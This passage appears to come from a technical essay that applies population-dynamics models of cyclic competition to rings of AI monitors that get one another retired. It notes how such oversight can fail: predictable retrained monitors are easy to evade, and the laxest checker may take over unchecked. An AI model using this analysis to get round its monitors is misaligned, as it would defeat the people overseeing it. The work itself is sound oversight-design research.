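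In the terms defined earlier, this is temporary domination that repeats without end. All three members technically coexist, because no share ever reaches zero in the equations. But unlike in the zero-sum game, the shares have no floor, and each decline goes deeper than the last. In a passage that Barendregt and Thomas quote, May and Leonard called this behaviour "nonsense" as biology, because real populations can't fall below one animal. They predicted that after a few cycles a single species would be left. A company with a thousand monitors would have the same problem by the fourth spell, when the rarest member would make up less than one copy in a thousand.

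Even the average share never settles. If each spell lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before, each makes up about a third of the system's whole history by the time it ends. A's average share since the beginning keeps moving between about 47 per cent, at the end of each of its spells, and about 21 per cent, at the start of its next. Jaramillo, Mrad and Stepien (2022), in *Dynamics of a linearly-perturbed May-Leonard competition model*, credit the general result to the mathematician Gaunersdorfer. An audit based on the average share would give a different result depending on when it was done.

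The way losers are replaced can push a ring into this pattern. Szolnoki and colleagues compare two ways a winner can displace a loser. If the winner takes the loser's place in a single step, the members' shares circle. If the winner only removes the loser, and any member may later fill the empty place, the ring behaves like the May-Leonard model and heads for near-takeovers, even if most displacements still happen in a single step. A company would be using the second arrangement if it retired a faulty monitor today and filled its seat next week with a copy of whichever monitor was doing well at the time.

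In the May-Leonard model, the cycle itself breaks down if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both above 1. Each member can then hold off both of its rivals once it is well established, so whichever member has a sufficient head start wins and dominates permanently.

### Bringing back lost members

Biologists have studied the effect of mutation on these cycles, and the nearest counterpart for overseers is an operator who restores monitors that the contest has removed. In the model of Szolnoki and colleagues, a winner removes a loser at rate $p$, members reproduce into empty places at rate $q$, and any individual turns into each of the other two kinds at rate $\mu$. All three members settle at equal shares if

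$$\mu > \frac{pq}{6(p+3q)}$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 1, the threshold is 1/24, or about 0.042. The rate of single-step replacement doesn't affect it.

In a company with a thousand seats and both rates equal to 1, the balance point has 250 copies of each of the three monitors and 250 empty seats. The contest removes each copy at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time. At the threshold, each copy also mutates at a total rate of 0.083, twice the threshold because it can turn into either of two other kinds. So in each unit of time the contest removes about 188 copies, and the operators have to swap about 63 more at random. For any values of $p$ and $q$, the company must make at least one random swap for every three monitors the contest removes to keep the shares steady.

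That is a lot of interference with the results. Fewer swaps still help, but they don't stop the swings. Below the threshold, the shares settle into a regular cycle of constant size, called a limit cycle. Mobilia computed examples for a game in which a loss subtracts 1.225 points and the threshold is 0.0125.

| Mutation rate | What happens to the shares |
|---|---|
| 0 | Each member nearly takes over in turn, for longer each time |
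| 0.001 | Each member still nearly takes over, but the cycle is regular and much shorter |
| 0.01 | Regular swings around one third |
| 0.02 | Swings die away and every share settles at one third |

Even a very small rate therefore stops the spells from growing ever longer, but if an operator restored only an occasional monitor, each developer's product would still dominate at regular intervals.

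Mutation converts existing individuals, while restoration brings in new ones. Immigration is closer to an operator restarting a monitor from stored weights. Gilpin (1975), in *Limit Cycles in Competition Communities*, found that immigration, or any other mechanism that prevents extinction, turns the three-species cycle into a true limit cycle.

It also matters which members the operators restore. Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, tried many patterns of mutation and found stable cycles in every one, even when only one kind mutated into one other. But in one case, where mutation turns winners into the kind they beat, the third kind dies out if the mutation is fast enough. Operators could cause this in the company's ring if they converted copies of A into copies of B too quickly, to help B because it keeps losing. The extra copies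 of B would then drive out C, which B beats.

Restoring lost members also can't re-create a cycle if the members no longer form one. Jaramillo and colleagues added mutation at a rate of 0.03 to the May-Leonard model, including the case in which each species can hold off both rivals. In that case, one species wins outright if there is no mutation. Adding mutation shifts these outcomes only slightly, to stable states in which one species stays far ahead and the others are present mainly because mutation keeps supplying them. The equal balance became stable for all strengths of competition only at a mutation rate of 1/6 or more. All three monitors would be running whether one dominated or they were evenly balanced, so the operators would have to look at their shares to tell the difference.

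### Overseers that retrain against one another

So far only the number of copies has changed, but developers also retrain their models. Even in a fixed ring, A may therefore change how it checks B in response to what B gets away with.

Consider a monitor that can look for errors in code, forged documents or invented figures, and has time for one of these on each case. It gives each option a probability. A standard way to learn is *multiplicative weights*: after each round, the learner multiplies the probability of every option by a factor that grows with that option's payoff, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In symbols,

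$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{x_i(t)\,e^{\eta f_i(t)}}{\sum_j x_j(t)\,e^{\eta f_j(t)}}$$

where $x_i$ is the probability of option $i$, $f_i$ is its payoff, and $\eta$ is the step size, which sets how strongly the learner reacts to one round. When $\eta$ is small, each probability grows by roughly $\eta$ times the difference between its payoff and the average. That is the replicator equation taken in small steps, with the options inside one learner playing the part of the members of a population.

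Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, analysed the continuous version for a family of learning rules that includes this one. They considered zero-sum games with an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone) in which every option has a positive probability. They proved that play almost always returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often, and so never settles. Their proof describes the learners by the differences between their options' accumulated payoffs. Any region of possible states then keeps its volume as learning proceeds, so states can't all collapse onto one point. A quantity much like $D$ above also stays constant, which prevents the differences from growing without limit. Given these two facts, a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 for the motion of planets guarantees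 the return.

The result extends to networks in which each linked pair of players plays a zero-sum game, and one of the paper's examples has three players. A fixed ring is such a network if whatever A gains by catching B is B's loss, and likewise for the other two checks. Three overseers that learned in this way would therefore keep changing what they look for and repeatedly return to habits they had dropped.

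Actual training proceeds in separate steps, which makes things worse. Suppose two copies of the same learner play rock-paper-scissors against each other, both with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a step size of 1. The payoffs of the three options are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, as before. Multiplying each probability by e raised to its payoff gives 0.553, 0.222 and 0.244. Their product is still 0.03, because the payoffs add up to zero. But the three numbers add up to 1.019, and dividing each by this total reduces the product to 0.0283. The total is always above 1 unless all the payoffs are equal, so the product falls at every step and the probabilities spiral outwards.

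A smaller step size reduces the loss at each step but doesn't remove it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, and Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved that play moves away from a fully mixed equilibrium and towards the edge, where at least one option has almost no probability. Bailey and Piliouras showed that this also happens when the learners use different step sizes or reduce them over time. Cheung showed that in two-player games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium, if the step size is small enough, the probabilities of at least two options fall below any given level and then recover, infinitely often. Learning in steps thus turns the harmless cycles of the zero-sum game into something like the near-takeovers of the May-Leonard model, except that here a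 single way of checking dominates a monitor's behaviour.

Averaged over time, play again looks much closer to equilibrium than it does at any single moment. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that in the continuous version the average strategy approaches equilibrium. Cheung points out that with a fixed step size, the known guarantee is only that the average comes close to equilibrium, and how close depends on the step size. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same contrast in a randomized version of the algorithm, where the strategies in use are nearly always extreme although their average is close to equilibrium.

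The latest version of a retrained monitor may look for almost nothing except forged documents, so anyone who knows this can easily evade it. A developer could instead store every version and pick one at random for each case. That would amount to playing the average strategy, which is much harder to exploit.

### Learning rules that settle

A small change to the algorithm stops the spiral. The *optimistic* version of multiplicative weights replaces the latest payoff $f_i(t)$ with $2f_i(t) - f_i(t-1)$, as if the latest change in payoffs will repeat. When two learners are chasing each other round a circle, this makes each of them turn a little early, so the path bends inwards. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, the strategies themselves then approach it, not just their averages.

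They can be slow to do so. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, found that the slow convergence in the known guarantees reflects a real weakness of the method. For any number of rounds, there is a game with only two options per player in which play is still far from equilibrium at the end. Their explanation is that algorithms of this family don't forget the distant past quickly enough.

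Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, showed that this happens in games whose equilibrium gives some option a very small probability, $\delta$. Play then spends many rounds near the edge, where each step brings it only slightly closer to equilibrium. They proved that the distance to equilibrium shrinks at a rate of about $e^{-1/\delta}$ per round, leaving out constants, and that no better general bound is possible for this algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors with equal strengths, $\delta$ is 1/3. If a monitor's right policy is to check invoices for forgery in one case out of ten, $\delta$ is at most 1/10 and the rate is about a thousand times lower. Oversight often requires checks that are made only rarely, so this limitation is likely to matter.

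All of these theorems concern learners that have a short list of options and know exactly how each would have done, and neither is true of a language model in training. The theorems are better evidence that retraining overseers against one another can cycle than that any particular fix would stop the cycling.

### Training against past opponents

Engineers who train game-playing programs against one another deal with cycling by keeping old opponents. If a program trains only against the latest version of its rival, it can win by learning a counter to that version and forgetting everything else, and the rival can then do the same. In *fictitious self-play*, each program instead trains against the average of its opponents' past strategies, which tends to be much steadier than their current play. As the pool of past opponents grows, each new one changes the average less, so the target moves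 more and more slowly.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, measured how much this helps when a language model writes the competitors. They used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which small programs share one computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and repeatedly modified programs until it had a new champion that did well against earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 starting programs and varied how many past champions each new one had to face. There were 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions when each new one faced the ten most recent champions than when it faced only the latest.

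The programs also became better all round. In the longer runs, champions did increasingly well against human-written programs that they had not faced before. In a separate test, programs that the model had evolved against a single human-written opponent were specialists. Together they beat or tied with 96 per cent of 294 human-written programs, but each alone managed only 28 per cent on average.

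Other developers use the same method. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which language models evolve programs for 50 games. The system keeps every past champion permanently, and in games with more than two players it fills the other seats with a mixture of them, to guard against cycling.

These results are a problem for a company that wants a ring. Training against an archive should make each monitor harder to fool, but it does so by removing the narrow weaknesses on which a cycle depends. Kumar and colleagues also found that separate runs drifted towards the same general style of play, although the programs' code remained as varied as before. The drift was weak and showed up only statistically across many runs, and Core War is very different from checking invoices. But if monitors converge in the same way, three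 developers who each train against a large archive may end up with products that work much alike. The best of them would then have no particular weakness for another member to exploit, and the replacement rule would favour it over both of the others.

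## How long does a finite ring last, and which member wins?

In the equations, all three members of a plain ring survive forever, because every win replaces one loser with one winner and the product of the three shares never changes. But the equations treat shares as continuous, whereas a real company changes its monitors one at a time, and chance decides which ones meet. In a finite population, chance slowly reduces the product until one member is gone. The other two no longer form a ring, so one beats the other and takes over.

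To see why the product falls, start with 333 copies each of A, B and C. If A replaces one B, the counts become 334, 332 and 333, and multiplying them gives a slightly smaller number than before. In general, when A replaces a B in a population of size $N$, the product $abc$ changes by

$$\frac{c(b-a)}{N} - \frac{c}{N^2}$$

The first part cancels out on average over the three kinds of replacement, as in the equations, but the second is always negative. The average product therefore shrinks by a fraction $3/N$ per unit of time, as Dobrinevski and Frey (2010) calculated in *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models*. One unit is the time in which each individual meets one other on average. With a thousand monitors, the loss is 0.3 per cent per unit, so the average product halves about every 230 units.

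### The lifetime of a plain ring

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, worked out how long the ring survives when all three members are equally strong. Near the balance point, random replacements push the shares about equally in every direction. The shares therefore circle the balance point while diffusing away from it, and their average squared distance from it grows as $t/(3N)$.

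The ring ends when the particle reaches the edge, where one share is zero. The edge is a triangle, but the standard formula for this kind of problem needs a circle. Reichenbach and colleagues tried two radii, 1/3 and about 0.58. The smaller one predicted extinction too early and the larger one too late, but the average of the two, about 0.46, fitted their simulations very well. For a radius $R$, the average time to the first extinction is $3R^2N$, which comes to about $0.62N$. The chance that the ring has ended by time $t$ is approximately

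$$P(t) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{2t}{3R^2N}\right)e^{-2t/(3R^2N)}$$

Averaging the two radii is justified only because it works. The dependence on $t/N$ is better supported, because results from simulations with 100, 200 and 500 individuals all fell on the same curve. A random walk needs roughly $N^2$ steps to cover a distance of $N$ steps, and the population takes about $N$ steps per unit of time, so the ring lasts for a time proportional to $N$.

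If the company compares each monitor with one other per week, a ring of 100 monitors lasts about 14 months on average, and a ring of 1,000 lasts about 12 years. About half of all rings end before $t = N/2$, and about one in six is still going at $t = N$.

*Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics* (Schütt and Claussen, 2010) simulated three other replacement rules and found an average extinction time of about $0.54N$ for all of them, however strongly the payoffs influenced who replaced whom. *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (Claussen and Traulsen, 2008) calculated that the average drift towards the edge is the same as it would be if the payoffs had no influence, so by that measure a zero-sum ring protects its members no better than random replacement would.

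### Changing the odds

If a member instead gains more from a win than it loses from a defeat, the shares tend to return to one third each. A member can then die out only through a long run of bad luck, which has to be longer in a larger population. Dobrinevski and Frey distinguish three cases, which correspond to the three reward rules of the previous section.

| Reward rule | Behaviour in the equations | Growth of lifetime with $N$ | Going from 100 to 1,000 monitors |
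|---|---|---|---|
| A win earns more than a loss costs | Shares settle at one third | Exponential | Lifetime grows enormously |
| A win earns what a loss costs | Shares circle for ever | Proportional to $N$ | Ten times as long |
| A loss costs more than a win earns | Near-takeovers in turn | Logarithmic | About 1.5 times as long |

The favourable rule doesn't help every company, because the pull towards the balance point has to overcome the push of chance, which is stronger in small populations. Claussen and Traulsen calculated the size at which the two are equal. In one of their models, an individual compares itself with another at random and switches to the other's kind with probability $\tfrac12(1 + w\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in payoff and $w$ is the weight the payoffs carry. If a win earns one point and a loss costs $s$ points, the critical size is

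$$N_c = \frac{21}{w(1-s)}$$

For a loss of half a point, this gives 84 monitors if $w$ is 0.5 and 840 if $w$ is 0.05. With fewer monitors than that, the average drift is towards the edge even though the rule is favourable. Another replacement rule roughly doubled the threshold, so the figure depends on how the company replaces monitors.

Another remedy is to keep old members in reserve. *Dormancy stabilizes non-transitive competitive dynamics* (Chacón, González-Casanova and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which some individuals go dormant and return much later, as seeds do in soil. Without dormancy, the simulated ring collapsed to one type after about 150 generations in a medium-sized population and fewer than 50 in a small one. With dormancy, all three types were still present after 250 generations. In the paper's equations for very large populations, even a slow exchange with the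 dormant pool makes the equal balance stable.

The pool works because it preserves something close to the average of past shares. In a ring of equals, each member's share averages one third over the long run, so every return from the pool moves the population towards equal shares. An operator could do the same by filling a few seats from an archive of past deployments, choosing members in proportion to how often they appear there. This could bring back even a member with no running copies.

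### The law of the weakest

When the three members are equally strong, each has a one-in-three chance of being the last one left. In *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species*, Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2009) found that when the members' strengths differ and the population is larger than about 100, the member with the lowest rate of displacing its target is the most likely to survive. Its chance of survival approaches one as the population grows. They call this the "law of the weakest".

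Take the earlier example in which A replaces B at a rate of 2, B replaces C at a rate of 1, and C replaces A at a rate of 1.5. B is the weakest, and it usually wins as follows:

1. B seldom replaces C, so C flourishes. Its share at the balance point is 44 per cent.
2. C replaces A, so A stays scarce, with a balance share of only 22 per cent.
3. As chance widens the swings, A is usually the first to reach zero, and A is the only member that beats B.
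4. B and C are left, and B beats C, however slowly.

C has the largest share on average until the ring breaks, but it still loses.

To explain why the law becomes almost certain in large populations, Berr and colleagues looked at the widest path the shares can follow, on which one member falls to a single copy. In this example $a \cdot b^{1.5} \cdot c^{2}$ is constant along any path, so we can calculate how low the other two fall on the same path.

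| Monitors in total | Fewest copies of A | Fewest copies of B | Fewest copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 16 | 71 |

One unlucky replacement at the wrong moment is enough to eliminate A. B would go extinct first only if chance removed about seven more copies than expected in the smaller population, or about 16 more in the larger one. This number grows with the population, so any other order of extinction becomes less likely. The starting shares hardly matter unless one member is nearly extinct at the start, because the shares cycle many times before any member gets this close to extinction.

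Very small populations follow a different rule. With one copy of each member, the first replacement decides the winner. If A replaces B, two copies of A are left with one C, and C then replaces both. A replacing B is the fastest replacement in our example, so C wins 44 per cent of the time, B 33 per cent and A 22 per cent. Berr and colleagues call this the "law of stay-out", because the favourite is the member that takes no part in the fastest contest. The law describes populations of up to about 20, and between 20 and 100 the results mix the two laws. A company with three monitors should therefore expect a different winner from a company with three thousand, even if the replacement rates are the same.

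### When the law fails

The law assumes that each member's rate is constant. *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model with a randomly switching reaction* (West, Mobilia and Rucklidge, 2017) lets A's rate jump at random between a high and a low value, while B and C both have a rate of 1. A's average rate is 3, so by the law it should almost never survive.

If the rate switched many times before the first extinction, only the average mattered and the law held. If it hardly ever switched, each run stayed in the environment it started in, and A won half the runs, provided that its low rate was below 1. When the rate switched a moderate number of times and swung between about 0.5 and 5.5, A became the most likely survivor even though it was the strongest on average. A switch moves the balance point but not the shares, so shares that were safe before the switch may then be on a path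 to the edge. A monitor that is strict about one kind of work and lenient about another could have the same effect if the company's work changed every few months.

The timing of displacements also matters. The usual model assumes that they occur at random moments. In *Non-Markovian Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, Vilk, Mobilia and Assaf (2024) made A's displacements come in bursts separated by a few very long gaps, while keeping the average gap the same. If B and C again have a rate of 1, A is normally the most likely survivor at any rate below 1. When the standard deviation of A's gaps is 1.4 times their mean, one of their formulas lowers that threshold to 0.5. Most gaps are then much shorter than average, so A usually displaces B faster than its average rate suggests. A monitor that finds nothing for weeks and then uncovers many faults at once would be bursty in this way.

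The law is also specific to rings of three. *Performance of weak species in the simplest generalization of the rock-paper-scissors model* (2020) describes four-species simulations in which weakness sometimes made no difference on average and was sometimes a clear disadvantage.

### A ring of bacteria

Berr and colleagues' law fits an earlier flask experiment in which one of three strains of *E. coli* outlived the others, but that experiment was not designed to test it. Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020), in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, built a ring to test it. They engineered three strains of *E. coli*. Each makes its own toxin and is immune to that toxin and one other, so each strain kills only one rival. The red strain's toxin stops the green strain from making proteins, the green strain's toxin cuts up the blue strain's DNA, and the blue strain's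 toxin damages the red strain's cell membrane. All three grew at similar rates.

Liao and colleagues first mixed equal amounts of all three strains, spread them on agar plates at five densities covering a 10,000-fold range, and copied the bacteria onto a fresh plate every day. The blue strain took over four of the five plates.

On the fifth plate, all three strains were still alive when the experiment ended after 30 days. Blue had almost covered the plate, but a small patch of green had survived red's first attack and spread into blue's territory, which gave red room to expand. A robot then set out the strains in regular grids at three densities, to rule out luck in their placement, and blue took over again.

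Liao and colleagues then tested the strains in pairs to find out why blue kept winning. Red eliminated green before day 5 and green eliminated blue by day 6, but blue took 7 days to eliminate red, so blue was the weakest.

Blue could have won because it was the weakest strain or because it killed the strongest, red. To find out which, Liao and colleagues swapped the immunity genes, which reversed the ring while leaving each toxin as strong as before. Red now killed blue, blue killed green, and green killed red. If the strain that kills the strongest always wins, green should have taken over, but blue won again. Blue killed green slowly, so green had time to spread and wipe out red, blue's only enemy. Blue then eliminated green.

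The reversal is the most persuasive part of the experiment. But Liao and colleagues ran several conditions only once before repeating them at a different density, so we can tell little about how often exceptions like the fifth plate would occur. Bacteria on a plate also fight only their neighbours, so the experiment doesn't directly test the calculations for well-mixed populations, even though the same sequence of events explains both.

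Liao and colleagues also simulated the contest on a grid of 150 by 150 sites, with 100 runs for each setting, and found that the weakest strain didn't always win. When the middle strain was almost as weak as the weakest, the middle strain usually won. When its strength was further from both extremes, all three could coexist. When it was nearly as strong as the strongest, the weakest always won. The strongest strain won only when the simulation began with the strains in concentric rings and the strongest in the centre, where the middle strain shielded it from the weakest.

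### Could the laxest overseer inherit the system?

The law of the weakest suggests that the laxest checker in a replacement ring may end up taking over the whole ring. Suppose B rarely gets copies of C retired. C spreads and displaces A, the only member that was limiting B. Once A is gone, B slowly replaces C as well. The company then has a thousand copies of the monitor that was worst at getting its neighbour's faulty copies removed, and no other kind of monitor to check them.

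This can happen only if a flag moves a seat from the loser to the winner. If the company repairs the faulty copy, or replaces it with whichever monitor has the best overall record, leniency doesn't give B this advantage. The company would also have to run at least a hundred or so monitors of exactly three kinds, pair them at random, keep the displacement rates fairly steady, and never bring back a member that had disappeared. Most of these conditions are easy to break in software. For example, an operator can reverse A's disappearance, which is the decisive step, by restarting A from stored weights.

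To win, B also has to do some checking. If it never displaces C, the contest stops once A has died out, and B and C keep the shares they have then. The likely winner is therefore a member that checks slowly but still checks.

A low displacement rate isn't always a sign of laxity, either. The models include only how often one member replaces another, not whether the replacement was justified. A monitor that raised many false alarms would count as strong if the company believed them, while a careful monitor that flagged only real faults would count as weak. The survivor might then be the most accurate of the three, but it would still have nobody to check it.

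An operator who wants to keep the ring going should therefore watch most closely the member that checks the slowest member. In this example that is A, which is usually the first to disappear even though it displaces its target faster than the others do. Guaranteeing at least, say, fifty copies of A would prevent B from taking over in the usual way.

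## Does the number of members, or an extra link, change the outcome?

The calculations so far cover rings of three, but a company may have four or five kinds of monitor to choose from and may want some to check more than one other. Adding members or links can change which monitors survive. In a ring of four, for example, two monitors that don't check each other can drive out the other two.

### Odd and even rings

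The difference is clearest in the May-Leonard model, in which rivals hold one another back and the total population can vary. Take a simple version with $n$ members. A member's own kind holds it back with a strength of 1, the member that beats it holds it back with a strength of $\alpha$, and nobody else affects it. If $y_j$ is the size of member $j$'s population, and member $j-1$ beats member $j$, then

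$$\frac{dy_j}{dt} = y_j\,(1 - y_j - \alpha\, y_{j-1})$$

The populations balance when each has a size of $1/(1+\alpha)$. Suppose each is slightly off balance, by an amount $d_j$. Ignoring products of these small numbers, the deviations change as follows:

$$\dot d_j = -\frac{d_j + \alpha\, d_{j-1}}{1+\alpha}$$

If A and C in a ring of four each gain a few copies, and B and D each lose the same number, then each member's checker is off balance by the same amount in the opposite direction. Every deviation therefore grows at the rate $(\alpha-1)/(1+\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ is above 1, A and C keep growing while B and D keep shrinking. The same alternating pattern fits any ring with an even number of members. In an odd ring, at least two neighbours must deviate in the same direction, which weakens the effect.

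To find the exact limit, consider patterns that turn through the same angle at each step round the ring. A pattern has to join up with itself after $n$ steps, so the angle must be $2\pi k/n$ for some whole number $k$. Putting such a pattern into the equation gives the eigenvalues, whose real parts are the growth rates of the possible patterns:

$$\lambda_k = -\frac{1+\alpha\, e^{-2\pi i k/n}}{1+\alpha}$$

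The balance is stable if all the real parts are negative, which requires $1 + \alpha\cos(2\pi k/n)$ to be positive for every $k$. If $n$ is even, $k = n/2$ gives a cosine of −1, so $\alpha$ must be below 1. If $n$ is odd, the angle can't be exactly half a turn, so the lowest cosine is $-\cos(\pi/n)$ and $\alpha$ must be below $1/\cos(\pi/n)$.

| Members | Largest $\alpha$ at which all settle at equal sizes |
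|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4, 6, 8 and so on | 1 |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 1.06 |

In *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics*, the strengths of a member's two rivals must add up to less than 2. One of those strengths is zero here, so the other must be less than 2, which agrees with the limit for three members. A ring of three tolerates by far the strongest competition, and the advantage of odd rings fades as they get longer.

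### Alliances of non-neighbours

Above the limit, a ring of four has two stable outcomes. Either A and C win as an alliance or B and D do, depending on the starting shares. A and C don't affect each other, A holds off B, and C holds off D. If $\alpha$ is above 1, a few copies of B or D can't grow while A and C are at full strength. B and D can hold off A and C in the same way. If the two members of each pair start with equal shares, the larger pair wins, however small its lead.

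Murdie, Abrams and colleagues (2026) explain this in terms of enemies in *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities*. In a ring of four, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. The enemy of A's enemy is therefore C, which does A no harm. When A grows, it suppresses B, which frees C to suppress D, and that helps A. In a ring of three, C beats A, and the enemy of A's enemy is B, which A beats. When A grows, it suppresses B and so helps C, its own enemy.

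A and C, the survivors in the ring of four, each have about half the share, so neither dominates by the definition used so far. But each has lost both the member it checked and the member that checked it.

Odd rings with more than three members also form alliances, but these don't last. In a ring of five with strong competition, two non-neighbours lead at a time. While A and C lead, they suppress B and D, but nobody suppresses E. E grows and displaces A, so C and E lead. Then B displaces C, D displaces E, A displaces B, and C displaces D, so A and C lead again.

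These spells can lengthen faster than in a ring of three. A returning member has declined at the rate $\alpha-1$ during the previous two spells and recovers at a rate of 1, so each spell lasts $\alpha-1$ times as long as the previous two combined. The spells therefore grow longer if $\alpha$ is above 1.5. In a ring of three, the returning member has declined during only one spell, so the spells grow longer only if $\alpha$ is above 2. When $\alpha$ is 3, each spell is twice as long as the last in a ring of three and about 2.7 times as long in a ring of five.

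### Adding a fourth member gradually

Murdie and colleagues also studied intermediate cases between a ring of three and a ring of four. In their model, A, B and C form a ring, and C also suppresses a newcomer, D, which at first affects none of the others. As $\varepsilon$ rises from 0 to 1, that fraction of the suppression of A shifts from C to D, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the four form a complete ring. With $\alpha$ at 1.5, which a ring of three tolerates but a ring of four doesn't, their formulas give the following outcomes.

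| Fraction of A's suppression that comes from D | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.52 | All four at equal sizes |
| 0.52 to 0.67 | A, B and C, or A, B and D |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | A, B and C, or B and D alone |
| Above 0.78 | A and C alone, or B and D alone |

A company that handed over the job gradually would notice no change until about halfway, and would then lose one or two of its four monitors.

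A partial link can also help. When $\alpha$ is 2.25, each near-takeover in a ring of three lasts longer than the one before. But if D supplies between about 11 and 33 per cent of the suppression of A, all four members settle at equal sizes. If $\alpha$ is above 3, the four can't settle at equal sizes however C and D divide the work of suppressing A. When competition is very strong and C and D both do a fair part of that work, together they drive out A, which leaves B and D as the winning alliance.

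### When every loss is another member's gain

The zero-sum game, in which the winner takes the loser's seat, treats odd and even rings differently for another reason. As we saw, no member can die out in this game if there is a balance point at which every share is positive. Geiger and colleagues turn this into a test. Write the payoffs as a matrix $M$, and look for a vector $p$ with

$$Mp = 0, \qquad p_i > 0 \text{ for every } i$$

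If there is such a vector, all the members coexist, whatever the starting shares. If there isn't, at least one dies out.

Apply the test to a ring of four. Let A beat B at rate $k_1$, B beat C at $k_2$, C beat D at $k_3$ and D beat A at $k_4$, and write $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the shares. At a balance point, gains equal losses:

- A gains $k_1 b$ and loses $k_4 d$, so $d/b = k_1/k_4$.
- C gains $k_3 d$ and loses $k_2 b$, so $d/b = k_2/k_3$.

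Both can be true only if $k_1k_3 = k_2k_4$, and the equations for B and D give the same condition. All four members therefore survive only if the product of A's and C's strengths equals the product of B's and D's. Otherwise the pair with the larger product wins, even if it starts with a much smaller share.

*Coexistence and Survival in Conservative Lotka-Volterra Networks* (Knebel, Krüger and colleagues, 2013) gives a formula for how fast the collapse happens. If A beats B at a rate of 1.1 and the other rates are 1, a weighted ratio of the losing pair's shares (B and D) to the winning pair's (A and C) shrinks by about 10 per cent per unit of time. If all four start with a quarter of the total, B and D fall to about one copy in a thousand after roughly 250 units, or five years if a unit is a week. A small difference in strength may therefore do no visible harm for years.

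A ring with an odd number of members passes the test however strong its contests are. If one member is left out, the others can be paired off with their neighbours, and the left-out member's balance share is proportional to the product of the strengths of the contests within those pairs. In a ring of five, leaving out A gives the pairs B–C and D–E, so A's share is proportional to $k_2k_4$. The strengths are all positive, so every member's share is positive too. In a ring with an even number of members, leaving one out leaves an odd number, which can't be divided into pairs.

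### Why the two models disagree about strong competition

Strong competition destabilizes every May-Leonard ring, but an odd zero-sum ring keeps all its members however strong the contests are. Doubling every strength in the zero-sum game only makes the shares follow the same path twice as fast. In the May-Leonard model, $\alpha$ measures how much a rival holds a member back compared with the member's own kind. Raising $\alpha$ increases the losers' losses without directly benefiting the winners, which has the same effect as the earlier reward rule under which a loss takes away more than a win adds.

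When competition in the May-Leonard model is weak, so that each member mainly limits itself, every population tends to return to the balance point, even in a ring of four. The zero-sum game has no such self-limitation, so any mismatch between the two products eventually eliminates one pair.

| Ring | The winner takes the loser's seat at once | The winner only holds the loser back, weakly | The winner only holds the loser back, strongly |
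|---|---|---|---|
| Three | All survive | All settle | Single members nearly take over in turn |
| Four | One pair dies out unless the products match | All settle | One pair dies out, depending on the starting shares |
| Five | All survive | All settle | Pairs nearly take over in turn |

### Extra links across the ring

A natural way to strengthen a ring is to let every member check every other. In the five-member version of rock-paper-scissors, each member beats two others and loses to two. Geiger and colleagues found that this game keeps all five members only at some strengths, unlike a plain ring of five.

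A small example shows what can go wrong. Let each member beat the next two round the ring, so that A beats B and C, B beats C and D, and so on. All the strengths are 1 except that A beats B at rate $s$. The balance shares of A, B, C, D and E are then in the ratio

$$1 : 1 : (2-s) : s : (2-s)$$

All five coexist if $s$ is below 2. If $s is higher, B and E die out, which leaves a ring in which A beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Moderate differences in strength therefore don't cause extinctions in this five-member game, whereas in a plain ring of four any mismatch eventually does. With the strengths Knebel and colleagues chose, however, all five members survived only at a single critical value of one rate. In simulations at that value, the time to the first extinction grew in proportion to the population. At other values it grew only with the population's logarithm, and it was shorter the further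 the rate was from the critical value.

A single extra link is safe or risky depending on its direction. An example is a plain ring of five, with all strengths equal to 1, plus a contest of strength $s$ between B and D.

| Extra link | New loop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| D beats B | B, C, D | All five survive at any $s$ |
| B beats D, $s$ below 1 | A, B, D, E | All five survive, but C has a smaller balance share than the rest |
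| B beats D, $s$ above 1 | A, B, D, E | A, C and D die out |

In the last case, adding one check leaves only two of the five monitors, B and E, and neither checks the other.

Under Geiger and colleagues' general rule, an extra link in an odd ring may close only loops with an odd number of members. A link between any two non-neighbours meets this condition in exactly one direction. Links that cross each other must also meet a second condition. In the ring of five, D beating B and C beating A are each safe on their own, but if both links are present and the product of their strengths is more than 1, the five can't all survive. Geiger and colleagues searched every network with up to nine members and found none with an even number of members that keeps them all at every choice of strengths. They found 1,473 nine-member networks that do.

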